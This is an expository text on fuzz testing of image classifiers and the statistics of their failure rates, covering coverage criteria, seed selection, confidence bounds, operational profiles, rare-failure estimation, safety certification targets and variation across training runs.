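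The results also weaken the idea that coverage rises with the number of failures in a test set. On SVHN, the ordinary test images reached 85.9 percent distance-based surprise coverage, while the sets containing only failing images reached 48 to 61 percent. The pattern was the same for the traffic signs but reversed for CIFAR-100. Some failing images may have been so surprising that they exceeded the upper bound and counted towards no bucket.

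Run time differed far more than coverage did:

| Criterion | CIFAR-100 run | Average over four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| LSCD | 2.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Neuron coverage | 40 hours | 19 hours |
| K-multisection coverage | 6.5 days | 2.2 days |

K-multisection coverage is slow because the fuzzer must track 1,500 sections for every neuron. LSCD needs only one distance per image. On CIFAR-100, about 74 runs with LSCD would take as long as one run with k-multisection coverage. Some criteria scale even worse. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that one criterion based on pairs of neurons takes |S| × (|S| − 1) × m² operations, where |S| is the number of tests and m the number of neurons. Running 1,000 tests on the small network of 236 neurons would take about 56 billion operations.

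Vekariya and colleagues recommend the criteria that need less computation, which is reasonable because the outcomes were so similar. The choice of criterion also made little difference when they retrained networks on the failures.

### Which seeds the fuzzer used

The selection strategy had a much larger effect than the criterion on how many seeds led to a failure. Vekariya and colleagues measured this as "seed queue utilization", the share of initial seeds that produced at least one failure. In their version of TensorFuzz's strategy, the fuzzer chooses from the five newest inputs and one random input, so it tends to keep mutating descendants of the same few seeds. Utilization averaged 7.0 percent with this strategy and 64.6 percent with DeepHunter's, which favours less-used inputs.

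Equalized Sampling, the paper's own strategy, limits how many times the fuzzer may mutate the descendants of one seed (100 by default). It averaged 77.6 percent and reached 99.4 percent on CIFAR-100, but on SVHN it did little better than DeepHunter's strategy (48.8 against 48.1 percent). Varying the limit between 50 and 250 changed the result by only about one percentage point.

These percentages are failure rates calculated over seeds, like the 70 percent that TensorFuzz reported for its compressed digit classifier. The networks, the kinds of mutation and the number of iterations stayed the same, but the average failure rate was 7 percent with one strategy and 78 percent with another, because a seed that the fuzzer never selects cannot produce a failure.

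### More inputs per second

A faster fuzzer can find more failures without better guidance. In *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Sui (2026) built a fuzzer that selects, mutates and checks many inputs at once on a graphics processor. Each seed image had limits on how far each pixel could change, and any image within those limits that changed the network's label counted as a violation. They compared the tool with their own version of a conventional fuzzer, which processes one input at a time.

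On three traffic-sign networks, both fuzzers activated every neuron at a threshold of 0.1, but the batch fuzzer found 73,316 violations, almost four times the conventional fuzzer's 19,229. The batch fuzzer found more even though it had 60 seconds for a whole group of seeds, while the conventional one had 60 seconds for each seed. Zhang and Sui attribute the gain mainly to speed, as the batch fuzzer processed 407 inputs per second and the conventional one 80.

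On CIFAR-100, the batch fuzzer reached higher coverage (64 percent against 57 percent) and found about four times as many violations. The higher coverage may not have caused the additional violations, since the traffic-sign result shows that violations can increase without it. Both increases could have come from processing more inputs.

The violation counts also show how strongly a search can concentrate on failures. If the batch fuzzer ran for the full 60 seconds on each of the three traffic-sign networks, it generated about 73,300 images, almost exactly the number of violations it reported, so nearly every image would have been a failure. This is plausible because, on average, half of its mutations followed the network's gradients, and it returned failing images to the pool with ten times the weight of images that only raised coverage. DeepHunter keeps failing images out of its pool.

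The work also casts some doubt on FuzzInsight's run times. The batch fuzzer tracked neuron coverage while processing hundreds of images per second, so the 40 hours that neuron coverage took on CIFAR-100 may partly reflect the implementation and the older hardware. Vekariya and colleagues expect the relative run times to stay the same on better machines, but rewriting the calculation could change them.

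### Comparing failure rates between fuzzers

A guided fuzzer's failure rate depends on both the network and the search. A tester comparing two networks therefore has to keep the search settings the same, and the experiments above show that there are many.

Fuzzing results depend on the time budget, mutation size and batch size. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the batch fuzzer had found 22,926 more violations than the conventional one after one minute, but only 13,708 more after an hour. Changing only the initial mutation step size in one version of the batch fuzzer moved its TinyImageNet count between 16,066 and 22,728. With a fixed time limit, larger batches found more violations in total but fewer per seed, because each seed went through fewer rounds of mutation. FuzzInsight's fuzzer had no strict limit on how much an image could change, since such a limit would have excluded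 fog and heavy blur. It will therefore tend to report more failures than DeepHunter on the same network, and some of the additional images may be invalid.

Failure rates can also have different denominators. FuzzInsight's experiments on CIFAR-100 produced 923,289 failing images in 21 runs of 15,000 iterations each (315,000 iterations in total). One iteration can produce several images, so dividing failures by iterations would give a rate of 293 percent.

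Coverage percentages are also hard to compare. Demir and colleagues replaced random mutation with a game-playing search algorithm that treats each mutation as a move and the gain in coverage as the score. They report higher coverage than earlier fuzzers on the same criteria. But invalid images can also raise coverage, as the experiments with DeepXplore showed.

Using identical settings for two networks does not guarantee a fair comparison, because a guided fuzzer responds to each network's internal values and so produces different images for each one. If the run is limited by time, the slower network is also tested on fewer images and may appear more reliable for that reason alone. Limiting the number of images instead fixes the second problem but not the first. To find out which network handles shifted inputs better, a tester can generate one set of images without using either network, as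 ImageNet-C does, and run both networks on it.

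## The statistics of a failure percentage

Running two networks on the same images removes the effect of the search, but the tester still has to turn the results into a percentage. Researchers use "failure rate" for several quantities, and their values can differ greatly within one test campaign.

### Four rates from one campaign

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a road-sign classifier works in bad weather. The tester takes 100 labelled sunny-day photographs that the network classifies correctly and makes 50 altered copies of each. About a third of the copies simulate an overcast sky, a third rain and a third dense fog. The last column of the table shows how often each condition will occur when the network is in use. All the figures are invented.

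| Condition | Copies | Failures | Failure rate | Frequency in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast sky | 1,667 | 33 | 2% | 90% |
| Rain | 1,667 | 167 | 10% | 9% |
| Dense fog | 1,666 | 666 | 40% | 1% |

Of the 5,000 generated inputs, 866 fail, or 17.3 percent. This percentage depends on the mix of copies, and would have been 40 percent if the tester had simulated only fog.

If the failing copies came from 60 of the 100 photographs, the test found a failure near 60 percent of the seeds. This percentage rises with the number of copies per seed. If each copy failed independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure among m copies would be 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p = 1 percent, that chance is 10 percent for 10 copies, 39 percent for 50 and 99 percent for 500. A rate calculated over seeds can therefore be high even when few copies fail, as may have been the case with TensorFuzz's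 70 percent.

If the run took two minutes, the tester found 433 failures per minute. This rate is useful for comparing two fuzzers on the same computer, but a faster computer would raise it without any change in the network.

The expected failure rate in use weights the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs: 0.90 × 2 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 40 = 3.1 percent. This is the only figure that estimates how often a user would see an error, and the only one that requires information from outside the test. It also assumes that simulated weather causes as many errors as real weather does.

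### Confidence intervals and the 3/n bound

Any of these percentages would change somewhat if the tester repeated the campaign with new random inputs. In the simplest case, the tests are independent and each fails with the same probability p. The number of failures in n tests then follows a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing by n gives the observed share p̂, whose variance is p(1 − p)/n, and an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for p is:

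p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 12 failures in 400 tests, the estimated failure rate is 3 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 4.7 percent. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many tests.

The interval accounts only for random variation in which test inputs were drawn. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that the estimate can be biased if the test inputs are distributed differently from those in use, and more tests of the same kind will not remove that bias. The interval also applies to only one trained network, and retraining on the same data may produce a network with a different failure rate.

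The formula breaks down when there are no failures, because p̂ = 0 gives an interval of zero width. A direct argument works better. The chance of n independent passes in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the largest p that would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the upper bound is p ≈ 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in 300 independent tests can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

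Small samples often contain no failures. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) reports experiments with a digit classifier that was 99.05 percent accurate. Of 30 small random samples, 18 contained no errors, which would suggest perfect accuracy. If each sample has 50 images, the probability of no errors is 0.9905^50, or 62 percent, so about this many error-free samples are expected by chance. The 3/n upper bound on the failure rate for such a sample is 6 percent, which is correct but not very informative.

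A tester can also work out the necessary number of tests in advance. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which deals with testing AI systems for safety-related uses, gives this approximation for rare failures:

n ≥ (z/d)² × p̂

Here d is the permitted error in the estimate, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. If the failure rate must not exceed p₀ and the tester expects it to be half that, setting both p̂ and d to p₀/2 gives n ≥ 7.7/p₀, or about 7,700 tests for a limit of one failure in 1,000. A test that allows no failures would need only 3,000 inputs, but a network that fails once in 2,000 inputs, which is within the limit, has a 78 percent chance of failing on at least one of them.

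### Many mutants from few seeds

The tests in a fuzzing campaign are rarely independent. If one blurred copy of a photograph fails, other copies probably will too, because the original may have been close to a decision boundary. The tester then learns less from the tenth copy than from the first.

Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two copies of the same seed. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all copies of a seed pass or fail together. When each seed has m copies, adding up the variances and correlations shows that the variance of the overall failure rate is larger than the binomial formula predicts by a factor of:

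1 + (m − 1)ρ

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. With 100 seeds, 50 copies of each and ρ = 0.5, it is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 5,000 tests therefore give only as much information as about 196 independent ones (5,000/25.5). For the road-sign classifier, the interval around 17.3 percent widens from 16.3–18.4 to about 12–23 percent. If none of the 5,000 copies had failed, the 3/n bound would have risen from 0.06 percent to roughly 1.5 percent.

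Making more copies of the same seeds hardly helps. With 500 copies of each seed, the campaign's 50,000 tests would be equivalent to only about 200 independent ones, which is the limit for 100 seeds at this correlation. The original 5,000 tests, spread over 200 seeds with 25 copies each, would be equivalent to 385. New seeds take more work when a person has to label them, so testers are tempted to reuse old ones.

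In practice, nobody knows ρ beforehand, but a tester can use a bootstrap to avoid estimating it. The tester draws whole seeds at random with replacement, keeping all of each seed's mutants, then recalculates the failure rate and repeats the process a few thousand times. The spread of the recalculated rates shows the uncertainty. The bootstrap needs results for every seed, so readers cannot run it if a paper reports only total failures and total mutants.

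### Weighting by use

The frequencies in the last column of the road-sign table are an operational profile, a description of how often different kinds of input occur in actual use. Software engineers have long used such profiles to estimate the reliability of ordinary programs. For K kinds of input, with frequency wₖ and failure rate pₖ, the expected failure rate in use is:

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

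The weights also show where more tests would improve the estimate. If the measured rate for dense fog is wrong by 5 percentage points, the rate in use changes by only 0.05 points, whereas an error of 1 point in the overcast rate changes it by 0.9 points. To estimate the rate in use, a tester should therefore spend most of the budget on overcast images, even though foggy ones yield twenty times as many failures. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that searches for failures usually ignore the profile, and so probably waste effort on failures that are unrealistic or very rare in use. However, a profile does not measure harm, so a tester may still care about fog, despite its 1 percent frequency, if drivers depend on the classifier most in those conditions.

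The profile itself is an estimate. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses groups of cooperating language-model agents, uses a usage log and a range of possible frequencies instead of a single value. In the statistical model it follows, if mₖ of the M inputs in the log are of kind k, the frequency of that kind lies between:

mₖ/(M + s)  and  (mₖ + s)/(M + s)

A larger constant s gives a wider, more cautious range. Suppose s is 2 and the road-sign tester has a log of 100 images, of which 90 are overcast, 9 rainy and 1 foggy. The frequency of fog could then be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.9 percent, and the failure rate in use from 3.1 to 3.8 percent. With the same proportions in a log of 10,000 images, the range nearly vanishes. But the tester cannot tell from a summer log, however long, how much fog there will be in November.

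### Failure rates in small cells

Weather conditions are broad categories, and the network's failure rate may vary widely within each. The reliability model in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should share one correct label. The cells have to be smaller than the minimum distance that usually separates real inputs with different labels. The model estimates how often inputs from each cell occur in use, samples inputs within the cell to estimate its failure rate, and adds up the failure rates weighted by how often each cell occurs.

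In the simplest case study, a network had to sort points in a square of 62,500 cells into two classes. The failure rate was 0.30 percent when all cells counted equally and 0.49 percent when they were weighted by use, because inputs were most common near the boundary between the classes, where the network made its mistakes. For an MNIST digit classifier, weighting reduced the rate from 10.7 to 3.7 percent. The classifier's error on the ordinary test set was 2.35 percent. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the two rates were almost the same (23.8 and 23.4 percent), and both were far above the test error of 8.5 percent.

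These estimates depend on strong assumptions, most of which Zhao and colleagues discuss. They treated the existing dataset as a sample of the inputs the network would receive in use, although developers often collect equal numbers of each class for training. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so for images they worked in the latent space of a VAE and evaluated only the most common cells. When a cell contained no labelled example, they took the network's own majority answer as correct. If a network gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, their model records no failures there.

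The published confidence bounds also need careful reading. For the points in the square, the model gives an upper bound of 0.4899 percent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 percent. That bound fits the paper's formula only if the values listed as variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be about 0.9 percent.

Zhao and colleagues sum up their view as "DL reliability = generalisability × robustness", where DL stands for deep learning. A fuzz test that changes each seed only slightly measures robustness. To learn about generalisability, the tester still needs seeds that represent future use.

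### Correcting a search for failures

A guided fuzzer deliberately produces more failures than random testing would, so its raw failure rate is biased upwards. The bias can be removed if the tester knows how likely the search was to choose each input. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in use and q(x) its probability in the test. Importance weighting multiplies each result by the ratio of the two:

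estimated rate in use = (1/n) × sum over the n tests of fail(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The test draws x with probability q(x), which cancels the q(x) in the denominator, so on average the result is the sum of p(x) × fail(x), the failure rate in use. In the road-sign campaign, each condition made up a third of the tests, so an overcast image has a weight of 0.90/0.333 = 2.7, a rainy one 0.27 and a foggy one 0.03. The weighted failures add up to 33 × 2.7 + 167 × 0.27 + 666 × 0.03 = 154, and dividing by the 5,000 tests again gives 3.1 percent.

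For a fuzzer like DeepHunter, q(x), the chance of producing a particular image x, is unknown because it depends on every earlier decision about which images to keep. Weighting also cannot account for failures on inputs that the search could never produce, because there are no test results for those inputs.

Guerriero and colleagues designed a search with known probabilities. Their method, DeepEST, does not create new images. It chooses which of a large set of unlabelled images from use a person should label and test. It draws the first image at random. After that, it makes 80 percent of its choices with weights that favour warning signs, such as low confidence or internal values far from those seen in training, and the other 20 percent at random. If the set has N images and the method chose the latest one with probability q, the estimated failure rate after that test is:

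z = (1/N) × (failures found earlier + y/q)

Here y is 1 if the latest image fails and 0 if it passes, and the final estimate is the average of z over all the tests. In a set of 10,000 images, a failing image chosen with a probability of 1 in 200 gives a z of 2 percent, plus the earlier failures' share of the set. A failing image chosen uniformly at random would give about 100 percent. Both methods are right on average, but if the warning signs predict failures well, DeepEST's individual estimates vary much less than those from uniform sampling.

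On the digit classifier with a true failure rate of 0.95 percent, 200 random tests found 1.9 failures on average, while DeepEST found 44.6 when guided by confidence. Dividing DeepEST's failures by the number of tests would give a rate of 22 percent, more than twenty times too high. A sensible estimate requires the selection probabilities.

Finding more failures did not make the estimates more precise. The version guided by confidence found the most failures on all five networks that Guerriero and colleagues tested, but its accuracy estimates had a larger mean squared error than random sampling's on every one. A version that combined confidence with distance from the training data did better, with an error about a third to a seventeenth of random sampling's on three networks but 1.5 to 2 times as large on the other two.

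One reason for the mixed results is that a failure can occur without the warning signs. If a network is confident and wrong, the weights may give the image almost no chance of selection except through the random 20 percent. Its selection probability is then about 1 in 50,000, so a failure gives z = 500 percent and adds 2.5 percentage points to an average over 200 tests. Most samples will miss such an image and slightly underestimate the failure rate, while the few that include it will greatly overestimate the rate. *DeepSample* (2024) later compared eight sampling methods, five of them new, for both estimating accuracy and exposing errors with few labelled images.

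### Estimating very rare failures

Random sampling becomes impractical when failures are extremely rare. Importance weighting is difficult with images because the weight of an image can be a product of one ratio per pixel. If the ratio is 1.01 for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the weight is 1.01^784, or about 2,400. If each ratio is 0.99, the weight is about 0.0004. A few images with huge weights can then dominate the estimate.

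Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, instead split a rare event into a series of more common ones. They first define an input model, the distribution from which test inputs come. For digits, it was uniform random noise within a fixed distance of one original image. They also score each input by the network's highest output for any wrong class minus its output for the right class, so a score of zero or more is a failure. The method, adaptive multi-level splitting, then works as follows:

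1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the input model and score them.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the current level.
3. Copy the surviving inputs until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by a long series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its score below the level. This makes the copies different from one another.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the shares of inputs that passed each level.

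If six levels each keep a tenth of the inputs and 40 percent of the last group are failures, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million. The method stops and reports zero if the running estimate falls below a preset minimum, because otherwise it would never finish on a network that cannot fail.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network was small enough for exact verification, which had shown that it could violate 172 of 500 stated properties. Plain random sampling missed 8 of the 172, even with ten billion samples for each property. Splitting found a violation of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds rather than 3 minutes, and neither method reported a violation that did not exist. For the 8 missed properties, the 3/n bound correctly limited the violation rate to 3 in ten billion, but ten billion passes did not show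 that a violation was impossible.

The estimate depends on the input model. Independent noise in each pixel does not look like fog or a worn road sign, so a failure rate of 4 in 10 million under such noise is little guide to the rate under either. The estimate also depends on the size of the noise. Webb and colleagues followed an MNIST classifier through extra training intended to protect it against pixel changes of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Robustness to changes of 0.2 improved, but robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. They also note that the method is unsuitable when an attacker chooses the inputs, because an attacker needs only one failure, however improbable.

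### Behaviour seen only once

The methods above estimate how often a network fails, but a fuzzer that has found nothing new for hours raises a different question: how likely is the next input to reveal behaviour that no earlier input has shown? Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed an answer from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest will miss many rare species, but the number of species caught exactly once indicates how many remain. For a fuzzer, an input corresponds to an insect and a program path to a species. If f₁ paths occurred exactly once in n inputs, then:

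estimated chance that the next input takes a new path = f₁/n

To see why, suppose we set aside one of the n inputs and check whether its path is missing from the rest. It is missing for exactly the f₁ inputs whose path occurred once, so an input chosen at random would have been a discovery with probability f₁/n. This fraction is the Good–Turing estimator, which statisticians also use in linguistics and cryptanalysis.

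Böhme ran AFL on an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which gives an estimated chance of 7 in a million that the next input takes a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to 8 in ten million. No input had crashed the program. Because a new kind of crash would also count as a new path, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash. If the inputs had been independent, the 3/n bound for crashes alone would be about 2 in 100 million. Böhme's estimate is higher because it counts every undiscovered path, and most of these are harmless.

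The estimate can be too high or too low. A guided fuzzer learns as it runs, so its chance of reaching a particular rare path can grow. Böhme's initial tests with AFL were encouraging, but *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for unguided testing substantially underestimate the true risk in guided campaigns.

The estimate can also be far too high if one input can show many behaviours at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth test enters a long, rarely used part of a program. The number of code blocks seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f₁/n becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the tests that reach at least one such block, which gives three tests and an estimate of 3 percent. On eight real programs, the median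 error of their improved method was a fifth of the older estimator's.

To apply the idea to a neural network, a tester must decide what counts as a behaviour. Patterns of active neurons are a poor choice for bounding the failure rate, because a network can produce a familiar pattern and still give a wrong answer. Kinds of error are more useful. Suppose 5,000 random, independent mutants of digits reveal 57 kinds of error, such as reading a 4 as a 9, and 6 of these kinds occur only once. The chance that the next mutant reveals a new kind is then about 6/5,000, or 0.12 percent. As Böhme stresses for AFL, such figures apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. A fuzzer that only blurs images gives no information about errors caused by snow.

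### How far a failure rate can move

All these corrections need some knowledge of the inputs in use. Without it, a tester might hope to limit how much the failure rate could change using only the total variation distance D between the test inputs and those in use. For two distributions P and Q over K kinds of input, D equals half the sum of the differences in their frequencies:

D = ½ × (|P₁ − Q₁| + … + |P_K − Q_K|)

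No set of inputs can differ in probability by more than D, and the inputs that a network gets wrong are one such set. As long as the correct answers stay the same, the two failure rates can therefore differ by at most D:

|failure rate under P − failure rate under Q| ≤ D

This holds for every network, but the limit is usually too loose to help. In the road-sign example, the three conditions were equally common in the test but made up 90, 9 and 1 percent of inputs in use. The distance D is ½ × (0.567 + 0.243 + 0.323) = 0.567. From a measured failure rate of 17.3 percent, the tester could conclude only that the rate in use was at most 74 percent, when it was actually 3.1 percent. The two rates differ by D only if the network fails on all the inputs that become more common and on none that become rarer, and few networks fail this way.

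For images, the bound is often worthless. The corners of MNIST digits are black, so setting one corner pixel to the darkest shade of grey produces images that never occur in the original data. D is then 1, and the bound allows the failure rate to change from 0 to 100 percent, although the network's outputs would hardly change. D is also difficult to measure, because a classifier that distinguishes old data from new gives only a minimum for D, while calculating the bound requires a maximum. The bound is most useful for small, well-understood changes. For example, if only the mix of classes changes and D is 0.01, the failure rate can change by at most one percentage point.

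### What safety certification asks for

A failure rate of 3 percent might be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but regulators expect far lower rates from systems that can kill people. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Andrew Lohn compared the failure rates of image classifiers with the targets in industrial safety standards. Aviation targets range from about one failure in 1,000 hours for the least critical systems to one in a billion for the most critical. Automotive targets start at one in a million hours.

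The best ImageNet classifiers in 2020 got more than 1 percent of images wrong, even when the correct label only had to be among their first five guesses. A system that processes ten images per second handles 36,000 an hour. To fail no more than once in 1,000 hours, it must misclassify no more than one image in 36 million, an accuracy of about 99.999997 percent.

A better network makes fewer errors, but demonstrating a given error rate takes just as many tests. By the 3/n rule, showing that a network fails on at most one in 36 million images takes about 108 million independent images without an error. At ten images per second, that is 3,000 hours of video, and in practice it would take longer because successive frames are nearly identical.

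Lohn cautions that the targets apply to whole systems, so a single component can be less reliable. Engineers can compensate by adding a second sensor, letting a person intervene, or keeping the vehicle away from snow. Two redundant networks that each fail once in 10,000 images will fail together once in 100 million only if their errors are independent, and networks trained on the same data tend to share errors. Some standards avoid numerical failure rates for software because engineers cannot estimate them in the same way as rates of random hardware faults.

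For the most critical aviation systems, the 3/n rule would require 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument about ordinary software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They also showed that a record of success proves little without other evidence. If all failure rates seem equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running another s hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half.

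## Failure rates across repeated training runs

Developers often retrain a network many times before a release, after adding data, changing a setting or correcting some labels. A fuzz test after every run can show whether the latest network handles shifted inputs better than the previous one. But the failure rate may also change because the test inputs changed or because training is partly random, so the tester has to allow for both.

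### A test after every run

The tester needs two sets of shifted inputs, one frozen and one fresh. The tester makes the frozen set once, without using any of the networks to choose the images, and tests every network on it. After each training run, the tester makes a fresh set by applying the same mutations, at the same strengths and in the same numbers, to seed images that no earlier test has used.

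The fresh set is included because developers gradually adapt their networks to any test whose results they see. This can happen even if they never train on the frozen images, if they keep the changes that happen to lower the frozen set's failure rate and drop the others.

Suppose that after a dozen runs the network fails on 9 percent of 2,000 frozen images and 12 percent of 2,000 fresh ones. If the images are independent, the standard error of that gap is about 1 percentage point, so a gap of 3 points is probably not due to chance. The fresh images might be harder, though. To check, the tester can run the first network on both sets, since it was trained before anyone had seen a result from the frozen set. If it fails equally often on each, overfitting to the frozen set is the more likely explanation.

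A guided fuzzer, limited to a fixed number of mutated images, can then search for failures that neither set contains. The team shouldn't use its failure count to decide whether to accept a network, because the fuzzer runs a different search on each one.

The team also has to write down its threshold for rejecting a network before it sees the results. For example, it might reject any network that fails on more than 10 percent of the frozen set. With 2,000 independent images, a network whose true failure rate is 10.5 percent would still pass about a quarter of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 10 percent, the team has to set the threshold at about 9 percent.

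In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) trained four image classifiers and kept 21 versions of each, most saved after every tenth pass through the training data. Their aim was to measure how well monitoring programs could pick out images that belonged to none of the classes, such as house numbers and random noise. The classifiers' ordinary accuracy swung widely during the first 100 passes, when training was changing the weights in large steps, so testers should compare networks at the same stage of training. Versions saved during one run can't replace separate runs, because each one develops from the weights of the last.

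### Identical training, different failures

Training uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights and shuffle the examples. These numbers are all generated from one number, the random seed, which is unrelated to a fuzzer's seed images. Repeating the training with a different random seed changes only these random numbers.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, starting each from the same weights, already trained on a much bigger image collection. The BiT copies differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning, the final training stage. The researchers then tested every copy on ImageNet photographs, both unaltered and with the ImageNet-C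 corruptions at their highest severity. The table gives the average failure rate in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 24.1 (0.1) | 13.8 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 80.3 (2.4) | 44.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 90.9 (0.8) | 53.8 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 90.0 (0.7) | 48.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 39.3 (0.3) | 27.7 (0.2) |

The copies performed almost identically on unaltered photographs, but the spread between ResNet-50 copies was more than twenty times as large on pixelated ones. Some copies really were better at recognising pixelated photographs, because with 50,000 images, chance differences in which ones each copy got wrong would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points, too little to explain the spread.

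Ordinary accuracy correlated only weakly with accuracy on each corruption, and every confidence interval included zero. The intervals for correlations between pairs of corruptions also included zero. With 50 networks, these intervals extend almost 0.3 either side of the estimate, so the data can't rule out a modest relationship. But a developer who picked the network with the best ordinary accuracy would have had little reason to expect it to do well on pixelated images, and testing only pixelation would have revealed little about motion blur.

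D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. These networks can still behave differently on other data. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two features, the correct answer is x₁, and the two features are equal in every training image. Any weights that add up to 1 give perfect results, such as (1, 0), (0, 1) or (½, ½), so the random seed determines which weights a training run learns. If a blur then sets x₂ to zero, the network with weights (1, 0) is still right, the one with (0, 1) always outputs zero, and the one with (½, ½) outputs half the correct value.

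Some failures under shift have a different cause. The paper cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so any network that fitted the data well would have used them, and all the copies would fail alike on unmarked skin. A tester can partly distinguish the two cases by comparing several runs. ResNet-50's failure rate on altered contrast was around 91 percent in nearly every copy, which suggests a weakness of the whole procedure that retraining with a new random seed will not fix. Its failure rate on pixelated images varied enough between copies that choosing a different one would help.

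The researchers also fine-tuned ten classifiers of retinal photographs from the same starting weights and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more among the ten on these images than on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to score how similar two sentences are, by running the initial training five times and fine-tuning each resulting model 20 times. The versions matched human scores about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. However, the correlation between their gender associations for various professions and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

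These networks all date from 2020 or earlier, and current ones make fewer errors on such corruptions. BiT already made fewer errors, but its copies still differed from one another, and on images with altered contrast they differed more than the copies of ResNet-50 did.

### One network and its training recipe

A failure rate on shifted inputs describes one network with one set of weights. Repeated training runs with the same code, data and settings produce networks with a range of failure rates, and the rate from a single run is one sample from that range.

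If the results for ResNet-50 follow a bell curve, two copies trained with the same recipe will differ by more than 5 points on pixelated images about one time in seven. This variation is a strong reason to test after every run. A network retrained on slightly more data may have the same ordinary accuracy as before but a different result on pixelated images.

One run of each recipe is also a poor basis for choosing between recipes. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, five runs determine a recipe's average failure rate only to within about 3 points either way, and narrowing that to 1 point would take about 25 runs. Teams that can't do that many runs can vary the random seed in the fine-tuning stage alone, as with BiT and the retinal classifiers, but this leaves out any variation from the earlier, more expensive stage.

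Selecting the best of several runs is legitimate if the goal is to deploy that particular network. The best of ten ResNet-50 copies would typically fail on pixelated images about 3.7 percentage points less often than the average copy. Most of that advantage should persist on new pixelated photographs because the copies really differ. But publishing the best copy's failure rate as a result of the training recipe would be misleading, since the next run will on average be about 3.7 points worse.

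### Comparing two runs on the same inputs

Suppose that a team's current network fails on 200 of 2,000 frozen inputs and the new one fails on 180. The failure rate has fallen from 10 to 9 percent. Because both networks processed the same inputs, the tester can also count how the individual results changed:

| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 1,740 | 60 |
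| Old network wrong | 80 | 120 |

The new network fixed 80 failures and introduced 60. The other 1,860 inputs gave the same result both times, so they don't help show which network is better. If the two were equally good and the changes were independent, each of the 140 changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a new failure. The number of fixes would then average 70, with a standard deviation of ½√140, or 5.9. The observed 80 is 1.69 standard deviations above that average.

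McNemar's test uses the square of this figure. With b fixes and c new failures:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (80 − 60)² / (80 + 60) = 2.86

If the networks were equally good, a value at least this large would occur about 9 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.09), so the improvement could well be luck. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives about 11 percent. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement runs from −0.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

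The frozen set makes the comparison more precise. Two separate random sets of 2,000 inputs, with failure rates of 10 and 9 percent, would give an interval for the difference from −0.8 to 2.8 points. The calculation assumes independent inputs, so if many of them are mutants of the same seed image, the tester should resample whole seeds rather than individual inputs.

A drop from 200 failures to 180 could also have come from 20 fixes and no new failures. McNemar's statistic would then be 20, and the improvement would almost certainly be real. Both cases have the same two failure rates, so a report on repeated runs should also include the numbers of fixes and new failures.

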